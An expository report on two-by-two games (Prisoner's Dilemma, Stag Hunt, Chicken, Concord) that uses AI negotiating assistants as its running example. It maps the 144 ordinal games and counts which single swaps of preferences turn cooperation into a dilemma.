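# Which Small Changes to Incentives Turn a Cooperative AI Interaction into a Dilemma

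## What is a two-by-two game, and when is it a dilemma?

A two-by-two game is a model of a situation in which two players each choose between two actions, and the result for each depends on both choices. The model consists of the four possible outcomes and how much each player likes them. Game theorists began to study particular games of this kind closely around 1950. Since then, economists, biologists and political scientists have used them to explain why people, animals or states cooperate, and why they often fail to when cooperation would leave everyone better off. Researchers in artificial intelligence now use the same games to study how AI agents behave towards each other.

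Suppose one AI assistant acts for a woman who wants to rent a workshop for a few weeks, and another acts for the man who owns it. Each assistant knows its own user's constraints, such as the most she can pay or the date he needs the place back, and must decide at the outset whether to disclose or hide them. If both disclose, they can find the arrangement that suits both people best, which is worth 4 to each. If only one discloses, the one that hides gets 3. It bargains with better information but misses the best arrangement, because it can't propose that without revealing what it has hidden. The one that discloses gets 1, because it has given away its position. If both hide, they settle on a mediocre arrangement worth 2 to each. The numbers are invented for illustration.

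| | Second assistant discloses | Second assistant hides |
|---|---|---|
| **First assistant discloses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **First assistant hides** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In each cell, the first number is the first assistant's payoff and the second number is the second assistant's. Game theorists call this kind of table a payoff matrix.

AI agents already strike deals for people. In the experiment behind Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of the company's AI model Claude traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees and struck 186 deals, and nobody stepped in once the bargaining had begun. Some instructions push agents firmly towards hiding information. Under one prompt in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents that bargain on someone's behalf, the agent must treat the other side as an adversarial stranger and keep its user's limits and fallback options private.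 However, *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) points out that a shopping agent has to know something about its user to be useful, and some of that knowledge can reach the seller without either side deciding to reveal it. The matrix, which only includes the choice between disclosing and hiding, leaves out the possibility that an agent trying to hide information may disclose it by accident.

### Payoffs, rankings and equilibria

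A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is by the player's own preferences, which need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) says that when members of a group rationally pursue any goals, each may achieve less than if they had not pursued them rationally. Two assistants wholly devoted to their users can therefore face the same dilemma as two egoists.

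In the workshop example, the numbers from 4 to 1 only rank the outcomes from best to worst. The ranking would be the same if joint disclosure were worth 400 instead of 4, so it doesn't show how much better one outcome is than the next. It also doesn't allow comparisons between the two people, since her 4 might mean a small saving while his might mean that he can keep the workshop open. Many conclusions hold without this information because they depend only on which of two payoffs is larger for the same player.

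An action is dominant if it gives a player more than the alternative whatever the other player does. Neither assistant has a dominant action here, because the better choice depends on what the other does. If the other assistant discloses, disclosing brings 4 and hiding brings 3. If it hides, disclosing brings 1 and hiding brings 2.

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of actions from which neither player gains by changing action alone. Two of the matrix's four cells are equilibria. When both assistants disclose, one that switches to hiding drops from 4 to 3. When both hide, one that switches to disclosing drops from 2 to 1. The other two cells are not equilibria, because the assistant that disclosed alone could switch to hiding and rise from 1 to 2, and the one that hid alone could switch to disclosing and rise from 3 to 4. Players can also choose between their actions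 at random, which can add equilibria, but calculating the probabilities requires the sizes of the payoffs, not just their order.

Each assistant gets 4 in the equilibrium where both disclose and 2 in the one where both hide, so joint hiding is worse for both, which economists call Pareto-inferior. Joint hiding is still stable, because an assistant that expects the other to hide does best by hiding too. Hiding is also the more cautious choice, because it guarantees at least 2, while disclosing could yield only 1.

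### Four games from four letters

Game theorists usually call the two actions "cooperate" and "defect", and in the workshop example disclosing is cooperation and hiding is defection. Four letters then stand for one player's payoffs:

- R, the reward, when both cooperate
- T, the temptation, for defecting alone
- P, the punishment, when both defect
- S, the sucker's payoff, for cooperating alone

The assistants' ranking is R>T>P>S, which makes their game a Stag Hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can bring down a stag together, while each can catch a hare alone. T stands for "temptation", which fits the Stag Hunt badly because players prefer R to T. The letters come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players prefer T to R.

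The matrices below show three other rankings that matter as much. They keep the example's actions and change only the order of the payoffs. Bold type marks the equilibria.

| Game | First assistant | Second discloses | Second hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (T>R>P>S) | discloses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| | hides | 4, 1 | **2, 2** |
| Chicken (T>R>S>P) | discloses | 3, 3 | **2, 4** |
| | hides | **4, 2** | 1, 1 |
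| Stag Hunt (R>T>P>S) | discloses | **4, 4** | 1, 3 |
| | hides | 3, 1 | **2, 2** |
| Concord (R>T>S>P) | discloses | **4, 4** | 2, 3 |
| | hides | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times to see whether people would end up at the equilibrium. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor invites to confess. In the workshop version, each assistant most wants to learn the other side's constraints while keeping its own secret. Hiding is then dominant because it brings 4 instead of 3 against an assistant that discloses, and 2 instead of 1 against one that hides. Both assistants therefore hide and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had disclosed.

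Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. The workshop example becomes a game of Chicken if the deal collapses whenever both assistants hide, making that outcome worse for each assistant than disclosing alone. Joint disclosure is unstable because each assistant would gain by hiding alone. In each of the two equilibria, one assistant hides and gets 4, while the other discloses and gets 2. If both hide in the hope of getting 4, each gets 1.

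In Concord, disclosing is the dominant strategy for both players, and both get their best outcome. Bruns (2018) observes in *From Tragedy to Win-win* that players reach this outcome even if each considers only its own payoffs.

Two comparisons distinguish the four games. Whether R or T is larger determines the best response to a player who cooperates, and whether P or S is larger determines the best response to one who defects. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call T>R greed and P>S fear. A player's motive to defect is greed in Chicken, fear in a Stag Hunt, and both in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while a player in Concord has neither motive.

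The same four patterns appear when players don't reason about their choices. *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (Cooney, 2019) describes a population in which whichever action earns more becomes more common. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors take over. In Chicken, cooperators and defectors settle into a stable mixture. In a Stag Hunt, the starting proportions determine which group takes over. In the fourth game, which Cooney calls the Prisoners' Delight, cooperators take over.

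### Two meanings of "dilemma"

Everyone agrees that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a dilemma, but people disagree about whether Chicken and the Stag Hunt are. *Archetypal games generate diverse models of power, conflict, and cooperation* (Bruns and Kimmich, 2021) contrasts a narrow definition, which requires that dominant actions lead the players to an inferior equilibrium, with a looser one that includes many conflicts between individual and collective interest.

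Here, a strict dilemma is a game whose only equilibrium is worse for both players than some other outcome. This is slightly wider than the narrow definition, because a game can qualify when only one player has a dominant action. Suppose the owner's assistant ranks the outcomes as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, while the renter's ranks them as in a Stag Hunt. The owner's assistant hides whatever the other does. The renter's assistant would disclose if the other did, but it can work out that the other will hide, so it hides too and gets 2 instead of 1. Both end up with 2, when joint disclosure would have given the owner's assistant 3 and the renter's 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this type of game a "common knowledge" Prisoner's Dilemma. The name fits because the renter's assistant has to know the other's ranking and trust it to act on that ranking. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma,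 each player needs to know only its own payoffs.

Research on learning agents usually uses the broad sense. Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions: R>P, R>S, 2R>T+S, and either greed (T>R) or fear (P>S). *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses the same conditions. The third ensures that steady cooperation is better than an even chance of being the lone defector or the lone cooperator. Ranking the payoffs isn't enough to check this condition, because it compares sums. If the ranks in the Chicken matrix above are read as payoffs, the matrix fails, since 2R and T+S both equal 6. The Chicken matrix of Leibo and colleagues has R=3, T=4, S=1 and P=0, so it passes, with 2R equal to 6 and T+S equal to 5. The two matrices have the same ranking but only the second counts as a dilemma, so anyone who classifies games by rank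 alone has to drop the third condition.

Bruns has a good reason for keeping the Stag Hunt on the list of dilemmas. Its best outcome is stable, but a player who tries for it risks the worst one, and distrust alone can keep both players at a payoff of 2. The strict sense of "dilemma" misses this danger, but it does show where trust stops helping. Two assistants that each expect the other to disclose will both disclose in a Stag Hunt, whereas in a strict dilemma at least one of them would hide even from a partner it trusted.

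Any count of how often cooperation breaks down depends on which of the two senses is used. When both players have the same ranking and no two outcomes tie, there are twelve different two-by-two games. Only the Prisoner's Dilemma is a dilemma in the strict sense. Five are dilemmas in the broad sense, which drops the third condition: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt, and two relatives of the Stag Hunt in which joint defection ranks second. In the broad sense, the two assistants are in a dilemma before anything has gone wrong. A change from Concord to the Stag Hunt would also count as creating a dilemma, even though joint disclosure is an equilibrium in both games.

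Neither count includes every failure of cooperation. When the players' payoffs differ, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) classifies a game as a dilemma only if both players have greed or both have fear. Suppose one assistant ranks the outcomes as in Chicken and the other as in the Stag Hunt, so that the first has only greed and the second only fear. Starting from joint disclosure, the first switches to hiding, and the second then hides too. The first goes back to disclosing to escape its worst outcome, and the second follows. No pair of actions is stable, so joint disclosure does not last, even though the game is not a dilemma in either sense. A count of dilemmas can therefore differ from a count of cases where cooperation stops being stable.

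The matrix can also leave out important differences between games. Leibo and colleagues trained agents on two video games, one about gathering apples and one about hunting in a pack, and calculated R, T, P and S from matches between more and less cooperative agents. Both games came out as Prisoner's Dilemmas, but the researchers found a factor that encouraged cooperation in one and discouraged it in the other.

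### When the ranking is slightly wrong

So far we have assumed that each assistant ranks the outcomes exactly as its user would want. A real assistant has to learn that ranking from training, instructions or a conversation. The interviews in Project Deal lasted less than ten minutes, and one employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to the one its user already owned. That mistake did little harm, but an assistant that has learned to value a bargaining edge slightly too highly might rank hiding alone just above joint disclosure, swapping the two best outcomes in its user's ranking. A ranking of four outcomes has three pairs of neighbours, so there are three ways for each assistant's ranking to be wrong by a single swap of neighbours.

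Cooperation can fail even when an agent's learned ranking differs only slightly from the intended one. The owner's assistant had the ranking of a Prisoner's Dilemma, which differs from the Stag Hunt's only in the order of the top two outcomes, and that was enough to make both assistants hide.

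## How are the games classified, and what makes two of them neighbours?

The workshop game turned from a Stag Hunt into a strict dilemma when one assistant's two best outcomes switched places in its ranking. To find out how common such cases are, we need a complete list of two-by-two games and a rule for which of them are close to each other. Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer published the list in 1966. The rule comes from Goforth and Robinson, whose 2005 book arranges the games in a kind of periodic table.

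### Counting the games

A player can rank four outcomes in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways if no two of them tie. Any ranking for one player can go with any ranking for the other, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 matrices.

Many of these matrices describe the same situation. If the workshop table listed "hides" above "discloses", the assistants would still face the same choices with the same consequences. Swapping the rows, the columns or both gives three more versions of each game. All four matrices are different, because no rank occurs twice for the same player, so the 576 matrices represent 576 ÷ 4 = 144 different games.

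The 144 games come from pairing 12 rankings for one player with 12 for the other. The names of the actions are arbitrary, so "cooperate" can mean whichever of the other player's actions makes a player's best outcome possible. The other player cooperates in both R and T, so that best outcome must be one of the two. Half of the 24 possible rankings put R or T first, which leaves 12 for each player. The table lists these 12 under Bruns's names.

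| Rankings that start with T | Rankings that start with R |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: T>R>P>S | Stag Hunt: R>T>P>S |
| Chicken: T>R>S>P | Concord: R>T>S>P |
| Battle: T>S>R>P | Harmony: R>S>T>P |
| Hero: T>S>P>R | Peace: R>S>P>T |
| Compromise: T>P>S>R | Coordination: R>P>S>T |
| Deadlock: T>P>R>S | Assurance: R>P>T>S |

"Cooperate" loses its everyday meaning in some of these games. In Deadlock, for example, both players prefer joint defection to joint cooperation.

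Each name stands for one player's ranking and for the symmetric game in which both players have that ranking. An asymmetric game has two names because, as Bruns and Kimmich explain, it combines the payoffs of two symmetric games. If the renter's assistant chooses the row and ranks the outcomes as in a Stag Hunt, while the owner's assistant ranks them as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, their game is called Stag Hunt–Prisoner's Dilemma. Twelve names are therefore enough for all 144 games, whereas Rapoport and Guyer had only numbered theirs.

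Rapoport and Guyer also ignored which player chooses the row. Exchanging the players leaves the 12 symmetric games unchanged and turns each of the other 132 into its mirror image. Those 132 games form 66 pairs, so Rapoport and Guyer counted 12 + 66 = 78 games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses games to test AI models for safety risks, mistakenly credits them with 144. The shorter list is fine for looking up a game, but a map of changes must include all 144, because a change in the renter's preferences differs from a change in the owner's.

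A complete list is practical only because the games are so small. If each player had three actions instead of two, there would be more than 1.8 billion different games without ties, even counting games that differ only in their labels as one. *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games* says that Rapoport and Guyer's approach may shed light on two-by-two games, but that its use for larger ones is not evident.

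### Swaps and layers

On Goforth and Robinson's map, two games are neighbours if a single swap turns one into the other. A swap exchanges two adjacent ranks in one player's ordering: 1 and 2 in a low swap, 2 and 3 in a middle swap, 3 and 4 in a high swap. Each of the two players has three possible swaps, so every game has six neighbours. *Game theory analysis when playing the wrong game* (2023) builds on the same idea by grouping each payoff matrix with the three others that a single swap can produce.

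Two symmetric games are never neighbours, because a swap changes only one player's ranking and so breaks the symmetry. Moving from one symmetric game to another takes at least two swaps, so an experiment that compares only symmetric games can't show what a single swap does. *TMGBench* (2024), a benchmark of strategic reasoning in language models, notes that research often concentrates on the Prisoner's Dilemma and a few other symmetric games, although most games are asymmetric.

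Distances on the map also have to allow for relabelling, which can show that two games are closer than they look. *GT-HarmBench* divides the twelve symmetric games into six familiar ones and their "duals", which it forms by exchanging T and S for both players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this exchanges the best and worst outcomes. If both players then exchange the names of their actions, R trades places with P, and T with S. The dual's ranking becomes T>P>R>S, which is Deadlock, and only one swap per player, between R and P, separates it from the Prisoner's Dilemma.

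The map has four layers. A game's layer depends on whether the two players' best outcomes lie in the same cell, the same row, the same column, or diagonally opposite cells of the matrix. The table of rankings gives the same division. If both players' rankings start with R, their best outcomes share a cell. If both start with T, the best outcomes are diagonally opposite. If one starts with R and the other with T, the best outcomes share a row or a column, depending on which player's ranking starts with T. Each layer has 6 × 6 = 36 games because each player's three lower ranks have six possible arrangements.

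Low and middle swaps rearrange only ranks 1, 2 and 3, so both players' best outcomes stay in the same cells and the game stays in its layer. A high swap moves one player's best outcome to a different cell but not the other's. This changes the relative position of the two best outcomes, so the game always moves to another layer.

Within a layer, alternating low and middle swaps take a player through six rankings and back to the start. Each column of the table is one such loop. A low swap turns the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking into Chicken, a middle swap turns Chicken into Battle, and so on down to Deadlock, which a middle swap turns back into the Prisoner's Dilemma. With one loop for each player, a layer is a six-by-six grid whose left edge joins its right edge and whose top joins its bottom, like the surface of a doughnut.

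The layers separate the games by number of equilibria surprisingly well, even though the rule for neighbours doesn't refer to equilibria. *TMGBench* counts 108 games with one equilibrium, 18 with two and 18 with none. All the games with two are in the same-cell and diagonal layers, and all those with none are in the other two layers.

If either player has a dominant action, the game has exactly one equilibrium, so the other 36 games are those in which neither player has one. In these games, a player whose ranking starts with R wants to match the other's action, and a player whose ranking starts with T wants to do the opposite. If both want to match, they can settle on joint cooperation or joint defection. If both want to differ, they can settle on either outcome in which only one of them cooperates. If one wants to match and the other wants to differ, one of them always has a reason to change,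 which is why the earlier pairing of a Chicken assistant with a Stag Hunt assistant kept cycling.

Goforth and Robinson also name larger groups. Four games that differ only by low swaps form a tile, and each layer has nine tiles. High swaps connect a tile either to one tile in one other layer, forming a hotspot, or to a tile in each of the other three layers, forming a pipe. The Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt, Concord and their twelve asymmetric combinations form one pipe. These are the sixteen games in which both players rank R and T above P and S. Inside this pipe, a high swap adds or removes one player's greed (T>R), and a low swap adds or removes one player's fear (P>S).

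### A path from the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Stag Hunt

The shortest path between these two games is two high swaps. In the matrices below, the renter's payoff comes first and bold type marks the equilibria.

| Game | Renter's assistant | Owner's discloses | Owner's hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | discloses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| | hides | 4, 1 | **2, 2** |
| Stag Hunt–Prisoner's Dilemma | discloses | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
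| | hides | 3, 1 | **2, 2** |
| Stag Hunt | discloses | **4, 4** | 1, 3 |
| | hides | 3, 1 | **2, 2** |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each assistant most wants to be the only one that hides, so their best outcomes are diagonally opposite. Suppose the renter comes to care more about a well-fitting arrangement than a bargaining edge, and her assistant's ranking changes to match. Joint disclosure rises from 3 to 4 for her, and hiding alone falls from 4 to 3. Her best outcome is now in the same row as the owner's, but both assistants still hide, as in the earlier example of this game.

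A high swap in the owner's ranking then puts both players' best outcomes in the same cell. Joint disclosure becomes an equilibrium, but joint hiding remains one.

If the owner's preferences had changed before the renter's, the path would have led through the mirror-image game, Prisoner's Dilemma–Stag Hunt, in which the best outcomes share a column. These are two routes on the map of 144 games but a single route on the list of 78, so the list doesn't show whose preferences changed first.

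### Ties

The renter's preferences can change gradually, and at some point she may find joint disclosure and hiding alone equally good. *Navigating the Topology of 2x2 Games* (2010) treats making such a tie as half a swap. Breaking the tie so that her original ranking is reversed completes the swap, so games with ties lie between the games without them.

On the path above, a tie in the renter's ranking changes nothing, because joint hiding is still the only equilibrium. Once her swap is complete, a tie in the owner's ranking is enough to make joint disclosure an equilibrium. But the owner's assistant would then do equally well by hiding, so this equilibrium gives the renter little protection.

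Allowing ties makes the count much larger. Each player has 24 possible rankings without ties, 36 with one tied pair, 6 with two tied pairs, 8 with three tied outcomes, and 1 with all four tied. That makes 75 rankings per player and 75 × 75 = 5,625 matrices. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), a classification by psychologists at the University of Haifa, counts 726 different games after removing duplicates, 78 without ties and 648 with at least one. Dividing by four no longer works, because a matrix with two identical rows stays the same when the rows are swapped. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) credits Fraser and Kilgour with the first classification of games with ties, in 1986, and gives 2007 as the year the map was extended to include them.

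Starting from ties also shows how closely related the most famous games are. If R equals T and P equals S for both players, each player's result depends entirely on what the other does. Bruns and Kimmich call this game Primal Exchange. Their example is a mask that protects only other people, so each person is well off if the other wears one and badly off if not.

Breaking the ties produces the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt or Concord, depending on which way each tie breaks. If wearing a mask is slightly unpleasant, T exceeds R and P exceeds S, which gives the Prisoner's Dilemma. If people slightly enjoy wearing one, cooperation is the dominant action, as in Concord. A very weak preference can therefore determine which of the four games two people are in.

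### Grouping by strategy instead of nearness

Rapoport and Guyer wanted to know what players would do in each game and whether they would be content to leave it there. They therefore grouped games by strategic properties. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* sets out their procedure, which begins by finding a "natural outcome" for each game:

1. If both players have a dominant action, they take it.
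2. If only one player has a dominant action, that player takes it and the other chooses the best response.
3. If neither has one and the game has a single Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning one that no other outcome improves on for both players, they choose that outcome.
4. In all remaining games, each player takes the more cautious action, the one whose worst result is less bad.

Rapoport and Guyer then divided the games into ten categories. A game is "absolutely stable" if the natural outcome is best for both players. In many of the other games, the category depends on whether a player dissatisfied with the natural outcome can force the other to switch actions by switching its own, or can induce the other to switch by threatening to switch. Games with two efficient equilibria and games with none have their own categories.

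This procedure separates the three games on the path. The natural outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma is joint hiding. Neither assistant can push the other towards joint disclosure, because hiding is dominant for both. The original taxonomy places the Prisoner's Dilemma alone in the category "strongly stable with deficient equilibrium".

Stag Hunt–Prisoner's Dilemma has the same natural outcome and the same payoffs there, but it falls outside that category. If the owner's assistant disclosed, the renter's would gain by disclosing too, and the owner would end up with 3 instead of 2. The owner can gain this way only if the assistants can respond to each other's choices. If each chooses once without seeing the other's choice, disclosing would not help the owner, just as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

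The Stag Hunt counts as absolutely stable, like Concord, because joint disclosure is its only Pareto-efficient outcome. This label is too reassuring, as the Haifa classification shows by considering a player who expects the other to choose the same action as itself with probability p. Cooperating yields R with probability p and S otherwise, while defecting yields P with probability p and T otherwise. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the player should cooperate if p is above 0.5. Raising the best payoff from 4 to 100 lowers this threshold to 0.02, while lowering the worst payoff from 1 to −100 raises it to 0.98. All three versions are Stag Hunts with the same ranking of payoffs, but a cautious player would treat them very differently.

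Grouping games by best responses instead loses information about how well the players fare. *Visualizing 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that keeps only which action each player prefers against each action of the other. That makes four comparisons, each with three possible results (one action is better, the other is better, or they tie), so there are 81 classes. Treating classes that differ only in labelling as the same reduces them to 15. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Concord end up in the same class because both players have a dominant action in each game. The two games are alike for predicting what the players will do, but both players get their second-worst outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma and their best in Concord.

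Bruns (2010), in *Transmuting Social Dilemmas into Win-win Games*, combines the two approaches by marking equilibrium payoffs on the map. In the family he calls Second Best, both players get 3, as they do in Deadlock. He also has families called Biased and Unfair, and smaller groups such as Tragic and Samaritan. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt–Prisoner's Dilemma belong together by equilibrium payoffs, because the only equilibrium in each gives both players 2, but Rapoport and Guyer's categories separate them.

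Bruns wanted a map as well as a list because he is interested in how new information, one player's action or a change in the rules can turn one game into another, and in how robust a good outcome is to such changes. A list of categories can classify the Stag Hunt as stable and the Prisoner's Dilemma as inefficient, but it doesn't show that two swaps separate them. Goforth and Robinson's arrangement is therefore the better starting point for questions about small errors in preferences.

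The map's weakness is that it counts every swap as a step of the same length. On the path from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the renter's swap left both assistants hiding, while the owner's made joint disclosure possible, so the number of swaps between two games doesn't reliably indicate how differently people will play them. The map also doesn't show how much a player's payoffs must change to cause a swap. If joint disclosure is worth 100 to the owner and hiding alone is worth 99, an error of slightly more than 1 is enough to reverse their order, but if hiding alone is worth 10, the error must exceed 90. Both versions occupy the same point on the map, and distinguishing them would require a map based on payoff sizes.

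## Which single swaps destroy cooperation?

The path from the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Stag Hunt took two swaps, but only one changed which outcomes were stable. Similarly, only some swaps threaten cooperation that already exists. Players have the most to lose in the 36 win-win games, where mutual cooperation is best for both players and is always an equilibrium. Each of these games has six neighbours, so there are 36 × 6 = 216 swaps to check. Of these, 24 stop mutual cooperation from being an equilibrium. Another 12 keep it as an equilibrium but add a second one that is worse for both players.

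### When T passes R

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if neither player gains by defecting alone. A player that defects alone gets T instead of R. If no outcomes tie, mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium exactly when R is larger than T for both players, and it stops being one when T rises above R for either player. P and S don't affect this, because a player gets them only if the other player defects.

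Joint disclosure becomes unstable once even one player would rather be the only one that hides. If the owner's assistant has that preference, it doesn't matter how strongly the renter's assistant prefers joint disclosure.

In a win-win game, both players rank R first. Only a high swap, which exchanges the first and second choices, can change that. It moves T above R only if T was second. The table shows what a high swap does to each of the six rankings.

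| Ranking | After a high swap | Has T passed R? |
|---|---|---|
| Concord: R>T>S>P | T>R>S>P (Chicken) | Yes |
| Stag Hunt: R>T>P>S | T>R>P>S (Prisoner's Dilemma) | Yes |
| Assurance: R>P>T>S | P>R>T>S | No |
| Coordination: R>P>S>T | P>R>S>T | No |
| Peace: R>S>P>T | S>R>P>T | No |
| Harmony: R>S>T>P | S>R>T>P | No |

The last four results have no name in the table because they don't start with R or T. Renaming one player's actions would make them fit the list of 144 games, but this report keeps the original names so that "cooperate" means the same thing before and after the swap.

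A single swap can destroy cooperation only if the player whose ranking changes starts with the Concord or Stag Hunt ranking. The other player can have any of the six rankings, and either player can be the one whose ranking changes, so there are 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 such swaps.

Four of the six rankings are safe, so neither player is vulnerable in 4 × 4 = 16 games. Each of the other 20 games has at least one swap that removes the win-win equilibrium. Sixteen of them have one such swap, and the four in which both players are vulnerable have two.

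The effect of swapping a player's top two outcomes depends on which outcome it ranked second. Suppose an assistant most prefers that both sides disclose. If its second choice is to hide while the other side discloses, an error that swaps the two gives it a reason to hide. If its second choice is for both to hide, perhaps because its user values privacy, the same error makes it prefer joint hiding. But it would still disclose to an assistant that disclosed, because it still prefers joint disclosure to hiding alone.

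In 12 of the 48 high swaps that don't raise T above R, P rises above R for one player in a game where joint defection was already an equilibrium. Joint cooperation and joint defection both remain equilibria, but the players now prefer different ones.

One objection to judging cooperation by equilibria is that an equilibrium takes the other player's action as given. The theory behind the Stag Hunt thresholds in *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* instead uses the probability that the other player will choose the same action. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when that probability is above a threshold. With the ranks as payoffs, a high swap raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 for a player with the Stag Hunt ranking, and from 0.25 to 0.5 for one with the Concord ranking.

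Under this theory, the swap makes cooperation harder to justify but doesn't rule it out. The theory has predicted people's choices in Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken experiments, and it might also apply to two copies of the same AI model, since they could well choose alike. But if neither player's choice influences the other's, a player that now ranks T above R still gains by abandoning mutual cooperation.

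### What replaces mutual cooperation

Suppose the owner's assistant in the workshop example has learned its user's ranking with the top two outcomes swapped. This turns the Stag Hunt into the strict dilemma described earlier. If both assistants start by disclosing, the owner's assistant switches to hiding, and the renter's assistant then hides too to escape its worst outcome. Both keep hiding, and each gets 2.

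The story ends this way because both assistants would rather hide together than disclose alone. But if the renter has nowhere else to work and the deal would collapse when both assistants hide, her assistant would rather disclose alone. The same might be true of the owner's assistant if the owner needs the money. The table below shows four versions of the example in which the owner's assistant makes the same error, with the renter's ranking and payoff listed first.

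| Who would rather disclose alone than have both hide? | Game before the swap | Game after the swap | Equilibrium after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither assistant | Stag Hunt | Stag Hunt–Prisoner's Dilemma | Both hide: 2, 2 |
| Only the renter's | Concord–Stag Hunt | Concord–Prisoner's Dilemma | Only the owner's hides: 2, 4 |
| Only the owner's | Stag Hunt–Concord | Stag Hunt–Chicken | None |
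| Both assistants | Concord | Concord–Chicken | Only the owner's hides: 2, 4 |

In Leibo and colleagues' terms, the error gives the owner's assistant greed, since T now exceeds R. What happens next depends on whether each assistant also has fear (P > S).

The same division covers all 24 swaps. The player whose ranking changes starts with either the Stag Hunt ranking, which includes fear, or the Concord ranking, which doesn't. The other player has six possible rankings, three with P above S and three with S above P. Each cell below therefore contains six swaps, three for each player whose ranking could change.

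| Ranking that changes | Other player has P>S (Stag Hunt, Assurance, Coordination) | Other player has S>P (Concord, Peace, Harmony) |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt to Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 swaps: strict dilemma | 6 swaps: one-sided win |
| Concord to Chicken | 6 swaps: no pure equilibrium | 6 swaps: one-sided win |

In a one-sided win, the player whose ranking changed gets its new favourite outcome, which is to defect while the other player cooperates. The other player keeps cooperating because it likes joint defection even less. That player gets its second-worst outcome in the 4 of 12 cases where it has the Concord ranking, and its second-best in the other 8. None of these games is a strict dilemma, because the winner can't do better. Bruns notes that the losing side may still find such an outcome distasteful and be reluctant to agree to it.

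Fear in the other player prevents one-sided wins, but it doesn't leave that player better off. When a player with the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking defects, a player with the Stag Hunt ranking retaliates, while one with the Concord ranking still cooperates. The Stag Hunt and Concord players both get their second-worst outcome, so retaliation lowers only the defector's payoff, from 4 to 2.

In the six games with no pure equilibrium, the players can reach an equilibrium by choosing at random. In Stag Hunt–Chicken, with the ranks treated as payoffs, suppose the owner's assistant discloses with probability p. The renter's assistant then gets 4p + (1 − p) on average by disclosing and 3p + 2(1 − p) by hiding, which are equal when p is one half. The same calculation for the owner's assistant shows that the renter's must also disclose half the time. Joint disclosure therefore happens only a quarter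 of the time, and each assistant gets 2.5 on average. If both always disclosed, the renter's assistant would get 4 and the owner's 3.

Other payoffs would change the probabilities, but both players would always do worse than under mutual cooperation. A player that mixes must do equally well with either action, so its average payoff equals what it would get by always cooperating, which is R when the other player cooperates and S when the other defects. Both players prefer R to S in all six games, so both average less than R. If mixed equilibria counted, these six games would also be strict dilemmas, and 12 of the 24 swaps, rather than six, would lead to a strict dilemma.

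### Swaps that add a worse equilibrium

Joint defection is an equilibrium exactly when P is larger than S for both players, because a player that switches to cooperation alone gets S instead of P. Both players' rankings meet this condition in 3 × 3 = 9 of the win-win games. Bruns calls all nine Stag Hunts, although only one is the symmetric game of that name.

A single swap can add this equilibrium if one player already ranks P above S and the swap moves the other player's P above S. P is directly below S in two of the six rankings, Concord and Peace. A low swap turns Concord into Stag Hunt, and a middle swap turns Peace into Coordination. Harmony also ranks S above P, but T lies between them, so one swap isn't enough. There are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 such swaps, because the player whose ranking changes can start from either Concord or Peace, the other player can have any of three rankings, and either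 player can be the one whose ranking changes. The new equilibrium is always worse for both players than mutual cooperation, because R is still at the top of both rankings.

In the workshop, this could happen if both users initially had so much to lose from a collapsed deal that their assistants had the Concord ranking. Suppose the renter finds a second workshop. Her assistant now prefers joint hiding to disclosing alone, but joint hiding isn't yet an equilibrium because the owner's assistant would still switch to disclosing. If the owner then finds another tenant, his assistant's ranking changes in the same way, and joint hiding becomes a second, worse equilibrium.

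A cautious player with the Stag Hunt or Assurance ranking defects, because cooperating alone gives them their worst outcome. With the Coordination ranking, the worst outcome comes from defecting alone, so a cautious player cooperates. If both players are cautious, they both defect after 4 of the 12 swaps and both cooperate after 2. After the other 6, one cooperates and the other defects, which isn't an equilibrium.

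The full count of the 216 swaps is as follows.

| Effect on the equilibria | Low swaps | Middle swaps | High swaps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation stops being one | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Joint defection becomes one | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Joint defection stops being one | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| No change | 60 | 60 | 48 | 168 |
| Total | 72 | 72 | 72 | 216 |

The 12 swaps in the third row are those in the second row made in reverse.

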